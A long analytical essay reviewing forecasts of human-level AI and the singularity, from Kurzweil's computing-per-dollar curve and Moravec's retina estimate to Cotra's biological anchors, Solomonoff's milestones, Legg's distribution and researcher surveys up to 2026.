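Forecasters who extrapolate the price of computing use the human brain as their threshold. They estimate how many calculations a brain does each second, predict when an affordable machine will match that rate, and then add some time for developing the software. Ray Kurzweil used this method to forecast human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

### The law of accelerating returns

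Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the inflation-adjusted speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers built across the twentieth century. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but these machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000.

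Kurzweil explains this with his "law of accelerating returns". Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress speeds up. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but by then another is ready to take over. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to replace them.

A mathematical version appears in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be computing speed per dollar, W the knowledge of how to build computers, and N the money people spend on computing:

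V = c₁ · W

dW/dt = c₂ · N · V

Better knowledge makes computers faster, and more computing produces knowledge more quickly. If N stays constant, W grows exponentially. If N also grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of W, and W becomes an exponential of an exponential. The 2001 essay claims the same result, but its algebra gives an exponent that grows only with the square of time.

Such a curve never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil rejected hyperbolic growth in knowledge because matter and energy appear to be finite. His dates therefore depend on when the curve crosses particular thresholds.

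### From 1,000 dollars to 2029

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to his machines is

S = 10^(6 · 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y. For 1900 it gives 10⁻⁵, or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion per second.

For the brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which comes to 2 × 10¹⁶. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶ as the amount needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does. Putting 10¹⁶ into the formula, with x as the number of centuries since 1900, gives

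6 · 3.4^x − 11 = 16, so 3.4^x = 4.5 and x = 1.229

which is late 2022, or "around the year 2023" in his words.

That date covers only the hardware. Kurzweil expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain. As AI Impacts reconstructs his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), the resolution of brain scans and the size of scan databases double every year, and researchers quickly turn the data into working models. On this basis, he expected a computer to pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge couldn't tell its conversation from a person's. AI Impacts points out that he never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. The six-year gap between 2023 and 2029 is therefore a judgement.

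The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor. In his appendix, Kurzweil estimates that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times more. With that figure, 3.4^x is 5 and the date is 2031, less than nine years later. The shift is small because a factor of 1,000 is only ten doublings, and each doubling takes less than a year on this part of the curve.

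Such short doublings have not happened. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter article that uses Kurzweil's data, finds that $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the 10¹⁶ calculations per second he had forecast. Growth from 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000 to 10¹⁴ in 2023 works out to one doubling every 18 months. In remarks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, he says that computing per dollar has risen 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939. That also averages one doubling every 18 months. Prices have kept falling, but the fall has not sped up as his formula requires.

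The table shows how much this matters. Its last column starts from 10¹⁴ in 2023 and assumes a doubling every 18 months.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | What it represents | Year on Kurzweil's curve | Year with steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | A thousandth of his brain estimate | 2013 | 2018 |
| 10¹⁶ | His brain estimate | 2023 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁹ | Every neuron in detail | 2031 | 2048 |
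| 10²⁶ | Ten billion brains | 2049 | 2083 |

With steady doubling, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by 15 years. That is modest for such a large error, but enough to move a forecast from the 2030s to mid-century.

### How 2045 follows

Kurzweil's argument for 2045, as AI Impacts reconstructs it, compares all the computing power that people buy in a year with that of all human brains combined, which he puts at 10²⁶ calculations per second.

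Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's purchases would then add 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to the capacity of all human brains. He did not think this change was profound enough to be the singularity. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's purchases would add 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He chose this level for the singularity and set its date at 2045.

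The formula in his appendix reaches 10²⁶ for $1,000 in 2049, slightly later than his date of 2045. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴. If spending on computing is a trillion dollars a year, the computing bought in 2045 would have 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, and a year's purchases would match all human brains as early as 2026.

The threshold is a bigger problem than those four years. By Kurzweil's own formula, requiring a billion times human capacity, rather than just matching it, delays the singularity by 23 years. AI Impacts asks why a billion times human capacity would be disruptive when matching it would not. A billion may be a reasonable upper limit, a level by which something drastic should already have happened. But nobody can measure how many times human capacity a singularity requires, whereas neuroscientists can at least try to measure how much computing a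 brain does.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec had been making this kind of estimate since the 1970s. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed because he had seen in his own work that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for computer vision.

His best-known estimate starts with the retina, a part of the nervous system whose job is well understood. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned as follows:

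1. The retina processes about ten images per second, each with a million points, and detects edges and movement at each point.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10 × 1,000,000 × 100, or a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

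This is a hundredth of Kurzweil's 2005 estimate, because Kurzweil counted the activity of individual connections, whereas Moravec asked how much computing an efficient program would need to do the same job. Moravec's approach seems closer to what an AI engineer needs, but it assumes that the rest of the brain is as easy to replace with efficient code as the retina.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives an unusually frank account of how his forecasts changed:

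| When he made it | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| End of the 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer built with weapons-laboratory effort | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

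His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over this period, while the budget he assumed fell more than a millionfold. Most of the delay therefore came from his growing doubt that anyone would spend huge sums on AI. Since 2020, AI companies have spent amounts closer to his 1974 budget.

Moravec also allowed more time than Kurzweil did for software to catch up with hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. But in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with 10¹⁴ instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

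### Biological anchors

Both men estimated the computing needed to run a mind. Modern AI developers need much more computing for training, in which a program adjusts itself over an enormous number of examples. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* on the computing needed for training. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defines transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

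The computing needed to run an AI is measured in operations per second, and the computing needed to train it in total operations. A brain that does 10¹⁴ operations per second, Moravec's figure, performs 10²³ in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, also took about 10²³ operations to train. It was nowhere near transforming the economy, so an AI trained in the same way presumably needs much more computing to do so than a person uses while growing up.

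Nobody knew how much more, so Cotra used several biological comparisons and gave each a weight:

- **Lifetime:** the computing a brain does between birth and adulthood.
- **Neural network, with short, medium and long horizons:** the cost of training a network about as powerful as the brain. The horizon is how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years. Longer horizons make each training example more expensive.
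- **Genome:** the cost of training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes of information.
- **Evolution:** all the computing done by the nervous systems of all animals since such systems first evolved.

She then estimated how much training a developer could afford each year. This depends on how much money developers will spend, how many operations a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. The forecast date is when the affordable amount reaches the required amount. Her model's median date was in the early 2050s, and her own median was about 2050.

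In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, thought the model was useful mainly for setting limits. He agreed that it treats computing as the only obstacle and assumes crude trial-and-error training that developers would probably improve on. But he thought that by 2060 developers could probably afford almost any training run that seemed necessary, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the chance of its arrival at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036.

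In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030. Her main reason was that she no longer thought the AI had to do nearly all the work of remote employees, especially scientists. She now thought that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly help to build the rest. She also found that she had underestimated the computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, but she ranked this as one of the least important changes.

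Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, finds that Cotra's forecasts of spending and the price of computing were fairly close, even though she made them before the data-centre boom. Her largest error was in algorithms, which she assumed would become about 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency actually tripled each year.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because she thought researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow test. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where there was more room to improve.

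Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing, which counts both hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Astral Codex Ten puts the whole gap at about twelve powers of ten. Closing it would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When a researcher put the measured rates into a 2023 version of the model, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, it gave a date of 2030.

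The biological part of the forecast has held up surprisingly well, partly because it matters less than it appears to. The very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the result. At the measured growth rate, a thousandfold error in the target shifts the forecast by about three years. An error in the growth rate is worse because it compounds every year.

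Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so it is too early to know whether her original forecast was wrong. But her model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as today's median forecasts, and by early 2026 few people who expected current methods to succeed still thought they would take until the 2050s.

### Is hardware enough?

The obvious objection to all these forecasts is that a fast computer is not intelligent without a suitable program. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. In a published exchange (Moravec and Hanson, 1998), Robin Hanson pressed this objection by asking whether, if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, one could speed up progress by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

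Large-scale training has since answered much of this objection. Developers no longer write most of an AI's abilities by hand, and more computing lets them train larger networks for longer. Astral Codex Ten credits the construction of giant data centres for much of the progress since 2020. Kurzweil was right that software would follow the hardware, but largely wrong about how. Although he mentioned training large neural networks and having computers read the world's literature, he considered copying the brain the most compelling route. His critics were right that algorithms matter a great deal, but they wrongly expected this to delay AI. Faster progress in algorithms is the main reason Cotra's date now looks too late.

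Thorstad (2024) raises a version of the objection that is harder to answer, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has produced roughly linear gains in performance.

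This only slightly weakens a forecast of human-level AI, because steady gains can still carry a machine past the best humans, as they did in chess. It weakens Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 more. A billion times as much computing as all human brains is a definite quantity, but he describes it as intelligence a billion times more powerful, and the price curve is no evidence that the two are equal.

Critics also object that exponential trends level off into S-curves. Kurzweil accepts this for each technology but expects the next one to continue the trend. The record of five technologies supports him, but four transitions are a small sample, and one can always save the theory by calling the latest improvement a new technology. The transition he expected around 2019 did not happen as he described, and the latest machine on his chart, an Nvidia chip, still uses an integrated circuit. Computing per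 dollar has continued to improve anyway, so the plateau has not occurred so far. The objection would be more serious for 2045, which requires about 40 more doublings from the 2023 level.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

Years before Nordhaus, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), argued in *The singularity and the knife-edge* that cheap computing could either become a negligible part of the economy or come to dominate it. He took Kurzweil's price trend seriously but thought its effect depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

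Suppose the price of computing falls a thousandfold, which takes 20 years if it halves every two years. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy about 32 times as much computing but spend only 3% as much on it. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy about 32,000 times as much and spend 32 times as much, and a growing share of the economy speeds up to the pace of Moore's law. Economic growth continues at its familiar rate of around 3% only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin called this case a knife-edge.

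He thought the elasticity was slightly above 1. He also suggested that it might stay near 1 because many problems may come to resemble weather forecasting, where each small improvement takes many times the previous amount of computing. Thorstad makes a similar argument. In *Singularity review repost*, Quiggin (2012) republished his review of Kurzweil's book and saw little he wanted to change.

The evidence up to 2024 favoured him. The price of computing had fallen more than a thousandfold, but the growth rate was about the same. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no clear rise in American economic growth between 2002 and 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession. Kurzweil himself acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

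The AI boom looks more like Quiggin's other case, because companies have spent far more on computing as it has become cheaper. They can keep doing so if AI replaces a wide range of human work. If it replaces only some kinds, we could not predict when growth will be transformed just by predicting when machine intelligence will become cheap.

### Kurzweil's dates at the end of 2026

Kurzweil kept both dates, 2029 and 2045, in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to his publisher's summary, AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of the decade and become superintelligent in the 2030s. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that he stood by both dates in an interview about the book. A later profile in the NZ Herald describes him pointing to the chart of computing per dollar to show that the singularity was 20 years away.

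His emphasis has changed, though. In 2005 he tied 2045 to machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. The summary of the new book describes people connecting their brains directly to AI and becoming a million times more intelligent. Merging with machines was part of his earlier vision too, but a forecast that requires it also depends on surgery, safety and people's willingness to be connected. We can't use the price of computing to date any of those.

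Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, is therefore right that people have not merged with AI in Kurzweil's sense, though Kurzweil did not expect that merger by 2026. In July 2026, the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* argued that AI could not yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. The claim about self-improvement looks weaker after METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

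Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looks much more plausible than it did in 2023, when the survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described forecasts ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Lifland and colleagues now favour 2027. If they are right, Kurzweil's date may turn out slightly late.

Kurzweil's date deserves more credit than the calculation behind it. The $1,000 computer is behind schedule, and brain scanning did not supply the software. AI companies compensated by spending billions of dollars on hardware and training their systems on enormous amounts of data. Kurzweil was right that computing would become cheap enough for human-level AI to be a realistic prospect in the 2020s, but he could not have predicted from his curve how much anyone would be willing to pay for it.

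## Dates given by AI builders and experts

Some forecasters base their dates on the work still to be done, which Kurzweil's curve leaves out. They judge which problems remain, who might solve them, and how long that would take. The earliest were mostly researchers who hoped to do the work themselves, and most of their dates were too early. Survey teams have since collected dates from thousands of AI researchers, most of whom have no plan to bring about a singularity.

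### Good, Solomonoff and the missing theory

In 1965, Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. He argued that designing one would require knowing more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and as a start he offered a theory of how groups of brain cells store memories and meanings. In a 1970 paper he gave a more specific date, around 1993 or 1994. No such machine appeared, but that doesn't make the 1965 forecast look foolish, because Good had only called the event "more probable than not", and forecasts made with that level of confidence should turn out wrong fairly often.

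In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) counted the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where modern AI research began, as Milestone A and estimated when six more milestones would follow. Ord's example of computers that double their own speed is a simplified version of a calculation in this essay.

| Milestone | What it requires | Estimated wait |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
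| C and D | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and one that can learn from almost any English text | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Near-human problem solving in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years of heavy investment |

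A transcriber of the essay added up the steps, allowing ten years for Milestone E, and got 2022 to 2076 for Milestone G. If the theory takes 2 to 25 years, the range Solomonoff thought more likely, the sum gives 2023 to 2051. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the first step. Solomonoff called it the critical bottleneck and complained that commercial AI was drawing bright students away from it.

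In the formula for his last step, c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, measured so that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community each year at the starting price.

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

The first equation says that spending adds researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. The second says that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. With humans alone, Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years, which makes A about 0.173. Combining the two equations gives

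dc/dt = R + A · (c² − 1) / 2

The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years if R is 1, 11.1 years if R is 0.1, and 21.5 years if R is 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

To turn this into a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. After 40 years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would have an R of 0.1 and would reach the "infinity point" 11 years later, in 2036. Solomonoff thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years was very likely, though he did not expect a literal infinity.

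The year 2036 is still ahead, but the calculation behind it has already gone wrong. Computing became cheap much faster than the calculation assumed. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the average rate in Kurzweil's later data, the same equations reach infinity in about 2006. Nothing of the kind happened then, because the equations only start to apply once somebody has a program that can do research, and cheap hardware can't substitute for that program.

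Developers also reached the milestones out of order. Language models can learn from almost any English text, and AI has begun to contribute to frontier scientific research, so developers appear to have reached Milestones D and E in at least some fields. They did this by training very large networks, without first finding the general theory that Solomonoff thought they needed.

### Dates as targets

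Yudkowsky was 17 when he wrote the first version of his essay *Staring into the Singularity* in November 1996, going by the dates in *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces a version of the essay's opening, which argues, like Ord's example, that once AIs do the research, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. Yudkowsky compared the trend in computing speed with an estimate of the brain's processing power and got a date of 2021. He added that "personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

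Yudkowsky based his 2021 date on trends, as Kurzweil did, but his earlier dates came from a plan. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for creating smarter-than-human intelligence. He called this an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he wanted to change the future rather than project it, and he wrote that the target was not the most likely date. He chose it because he feared that somebody would otherwise develop nanotechnological weapons first.

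The plan relied on a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, as they had with the Linux operating system. Companies would use early versions to help their programmers, and the profits would attract more developers. Within months Yudkowsky thought he understood the problem better and decided that a small private team might manage with fewer resources. At one point he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting the 2005 date if someone gave him $100 million a year.

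By 2001 the target had also become a forecast. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical review of Yudkowsky's predictions, quotes him as expecting his team's AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". In the original, he added that this was only a guess, as is always the case in basic research. The team never built such an AI.

Yudkowsky now calls everything he produced in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete" and says that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that this disavowal doesn't go far enough, because his accounts of his early mistakes mostly explain why he was slow to see the danger of AI, not why his dates and designs failed. The review deliberately selects his worst predictions, some of which he made when he was only about twenty,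 but it makes a good point about his method. As late as 2008, he expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but developers have needed enormous amounts of computing and data.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was designing his own general-purpose system, was the most explicit about the role of effort. In the mid-2000s he argued that a well-funded and determined project could bring about a singularity in about ten years. His own project remained small, so he could reasonably say that nobody had tested the claim. The claim is hard to use as a forecast because the ten years start only when somebody provides the money, and if the project then fails, its supporters can say that it needed more money.

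### Legg's distribution

Shane Legg's forecast has held up best. Around the start of 2010, the year he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, he reviewed his predictions in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. For about ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but the average of his estimates was 2028 because he gave some weight to the 2030s. He put a 90% probability on AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036.

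Legg looked at hardware trends and expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020, about two years before one did. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the date depended on algorithms. Neuroscientists had found that the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as some existing AI programs, which he took as a sign that AI researchers were on a workable path. He considered the cortex the hard part, but guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would build networks powerful enough to do its job, without waiting for neuroscientists to explain how it works.

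Carl Shulman objected in a comment on the post that other people with similar knowledge would give very different dates, and that to be 90% sure of an 18-year window, Legg needed to explain why they were wrong. Shulman named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind, who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and AGI, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted that his sample might be biased.

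Shulman's objection was fair, but events so far have favored Legg. Large neural networks did become the basis of general AI systems, and his forecast window runs until 2036. He has hardly changed his date since. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that. His earlier post did not make this distinction, so his original forecast could prove right for minimal AGI but several years too early for full AGI.

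### Why builders give early dates

The date in a trend forecast hardly depends on what any one team does. Someone who expects the necessary hardware in the 2030s or 2040s has little reason to think that a clever programmer could bring the singularity forward by decades, but builders think the right insight could. Yudkowsky held both kinds of date at the same time, 2021 based on the trend and 2005 to 2010 based on what he hoped to achieve.

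Selection also tends to favor short estimates among builders, because a researcher who thinks AI needs another fifty years of basic science is unlikely to start a project to finish it. A builder's plan also leaves out any steps he hasn't thought of. Solomonoff partly allowed for such steps by giving his missing theory anything from 1 to 50 years. His range extends beyond 2026, while Yudkowsky's has already passed.

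The builders were right that effort matters. Between 2020 and 2026 AI companies greatly increased their spending, and forecasters moved their dates closer as a result. But most of that money went into data centres and training, which only companies with billions of dollars could afford. The small teams had assumed they could avoid that expense by understanding intelligence better.

### What surveys of researchers say

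Surveys reduce the selection effect because they also include researchers who are not trying to build AGI. An early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked experts about "high-level machine intelligence", which could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040–2050, the source of that familiar range, and a 90% chance by 2075.

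The largest series of surveys began in 2016, when Katja Grace's team invited researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The 2023 survey widened this to six publication venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions stayed nearly identical, so the results are easier to compare than most. The table gives the years in which the combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

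| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The all-tasks date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys and are the most likely reason for the larger shift. Researchers apparently changed their dates after seeing a product, rather than adjusting them gradually as evidence came in.

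The gap between tasks and occupations appears in all three surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes it to full automation of labour also requiring companies to deploy the machines. But respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The order of the questions is a better explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents to that version gave dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a difficult case in mind, while people who answered about "every task" may have been thinking of tasks in general.

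The answers depend so much on wording that the direction of change is more informative than any single date. The forecast date for AI that can do all tasks was 45 years away in 2016, 38 years away in 2022, and 24 years away in 2023.

Grace's team ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods still listed the results of that survey as coming soon. In April 2026, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treated the 2023 survey as the latest. It also reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s.

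### A 2026 panel, and how to read its median

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition of AGI. The system had to be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A regular panel answered the questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026, including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", who have an outstanding record of predicting world events.

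The institute's headline median expert date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. On the assumption that it happens, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the year of even odds is nearer to 2057 than to 2050. This is approximate because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

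The panel also forecast where AI will rank on a ten-level scale of technological importance, which comes closer to forecasting a singularity. Electricity is at level 8 on this scale, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact since the summer of 2025, the superforecasters by about twice as much as the experts.

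These dates are surprisingly late for 2026, especially compared with the AI Futures Project's forecast that AI will be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. The definitions explain some of the difference, since an AI could transform AI research but still be worse than a good lawyer or too expensive to replace one. But someone who expects AI to take over research in 2027 would normally expect it to master other office work soon afterwards. The panel seems to doubt either that such AI is coming soon or that it would speed up everything else.

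Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 found a similar split. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and they broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding, then mathematics, then AI development. They disagreed about when this would happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Seventeen expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve the AIs most skilled at research for internal use. If they are right, outsiders could learn of a singularity some time after it happens.

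### Dates from laboratory leaders

The heads of AI companies have given earlier dates than most surveyed researchers have. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025.

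Musk's date was too early. In April 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute began its survey, the best AI on METR's test had an 80% time horizon of only about an hour and a half, while a good programmer can work reliably on much longer projects. Amodei's predicted period runs until the end of 2027, and people could disagree about what counts as "almost". By 2026 some leaders had stopped giving future dates. Altman, for example, said in July that the singularity was already under way.

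It is hard to know how much weight to give these statements. Company leaders see unreleased models and spending plans that academics don't, but an early date also helps them attract investors and staff. Legg is a useful check because he gave nearly the same date before DeepMind had anything to sell.

### The record of past predictions

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, drawn from a collection of 257 predictions about AI. The dates varied widely, but more than a third were between about 15 and 25 years after the prediction. The experts' dates contradicted one another so much that Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish them from non-experts' dates or from the dates in predictions that had already failed.

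Predicting an event about 20 years away is convenient for a forecaster, because the date is close enough to interest readers and funders but far enough away that few people will remember to check. Collections of forecasts like this one are also biased toward striking dates, because people are more likely to publish and repeat them.

**The Maes–Garreau claim.** Critics often suggest that people predict the singularity will arrive just in time to save them from death. In 1993 the computer scientist Pattie Maes listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. Their predicted dates roughly matched the years they would turn seventy. The writer Kevin Kelly later turned this into a "law" that most favourable predictions are for dates just within the predictor's lifetime. The law is named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

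Armstrong and Sotala tested a precise version of the claim, that people expect AI right at the end of their lives, by comparing each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. They found no such pattern, and many dates fell well before or well after the expected death. The forecasters in this section don't fit the law either. Yudkowsky's date, 2021, was the year he turned 42, while Solomonoff, born in 1926, would have been about 110 at his infinity point. Maes had probably noticed a real pattern among a small group of colleagues. Even if the law were true, it would only give a reason to distrust the predictors and would not refute their arguments.

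Past failed forecasts do not show that AI won't arrive in the next 20 years. People often compare AI to fusion power, which always seems to be a few decades away, but an event can keep seeming equally far off and still happen. A radioactive atom, for example, has the same expected time left however long it has lasted, and it eventually decays. Suppose AI had an even chance of arriving in any 20-year period, and forecasters correctly said so in 1965, 1985 and 2005. All three periods would still pass without AI one time in eight, which is unlikely but not extraordinary.

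The record is much worse for people who claimed to know the date to within a few years. Yudkowsky's best guess of 2008 or 2010 depended on his design working, and Good's 1993 or 1994 depended on a science of the mind that nobody had. Forecasters today who are confident of one particular year, for reasons other experts don't share, deserve the same suspicion. Doubt about narrow dates isn't a reason to favour a late one, though, because confidently ruling out AGI before 2040 also takes knowledge that nobody has shown.

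The recent surveys also fit the "always 20 years away" pattern poorly. The all-tasks date was about 45 years away in 2016, and that distance had shrunk by 21 years by 2023. If researchers had kept pushing the date back, the distance would have stayed about the same. They could still have overreacted to chatbots, but that would be a different mistake from the one Armstrong and Sotala found.

Forecasts of next year's test scores can be checked much sooner than forecasts of a singularity. In 2025 researchers compared earlier forecasts with AI's results on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Both domain experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on all three, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The 2026 panel may have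 repeated the error. Its median expert predicted that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

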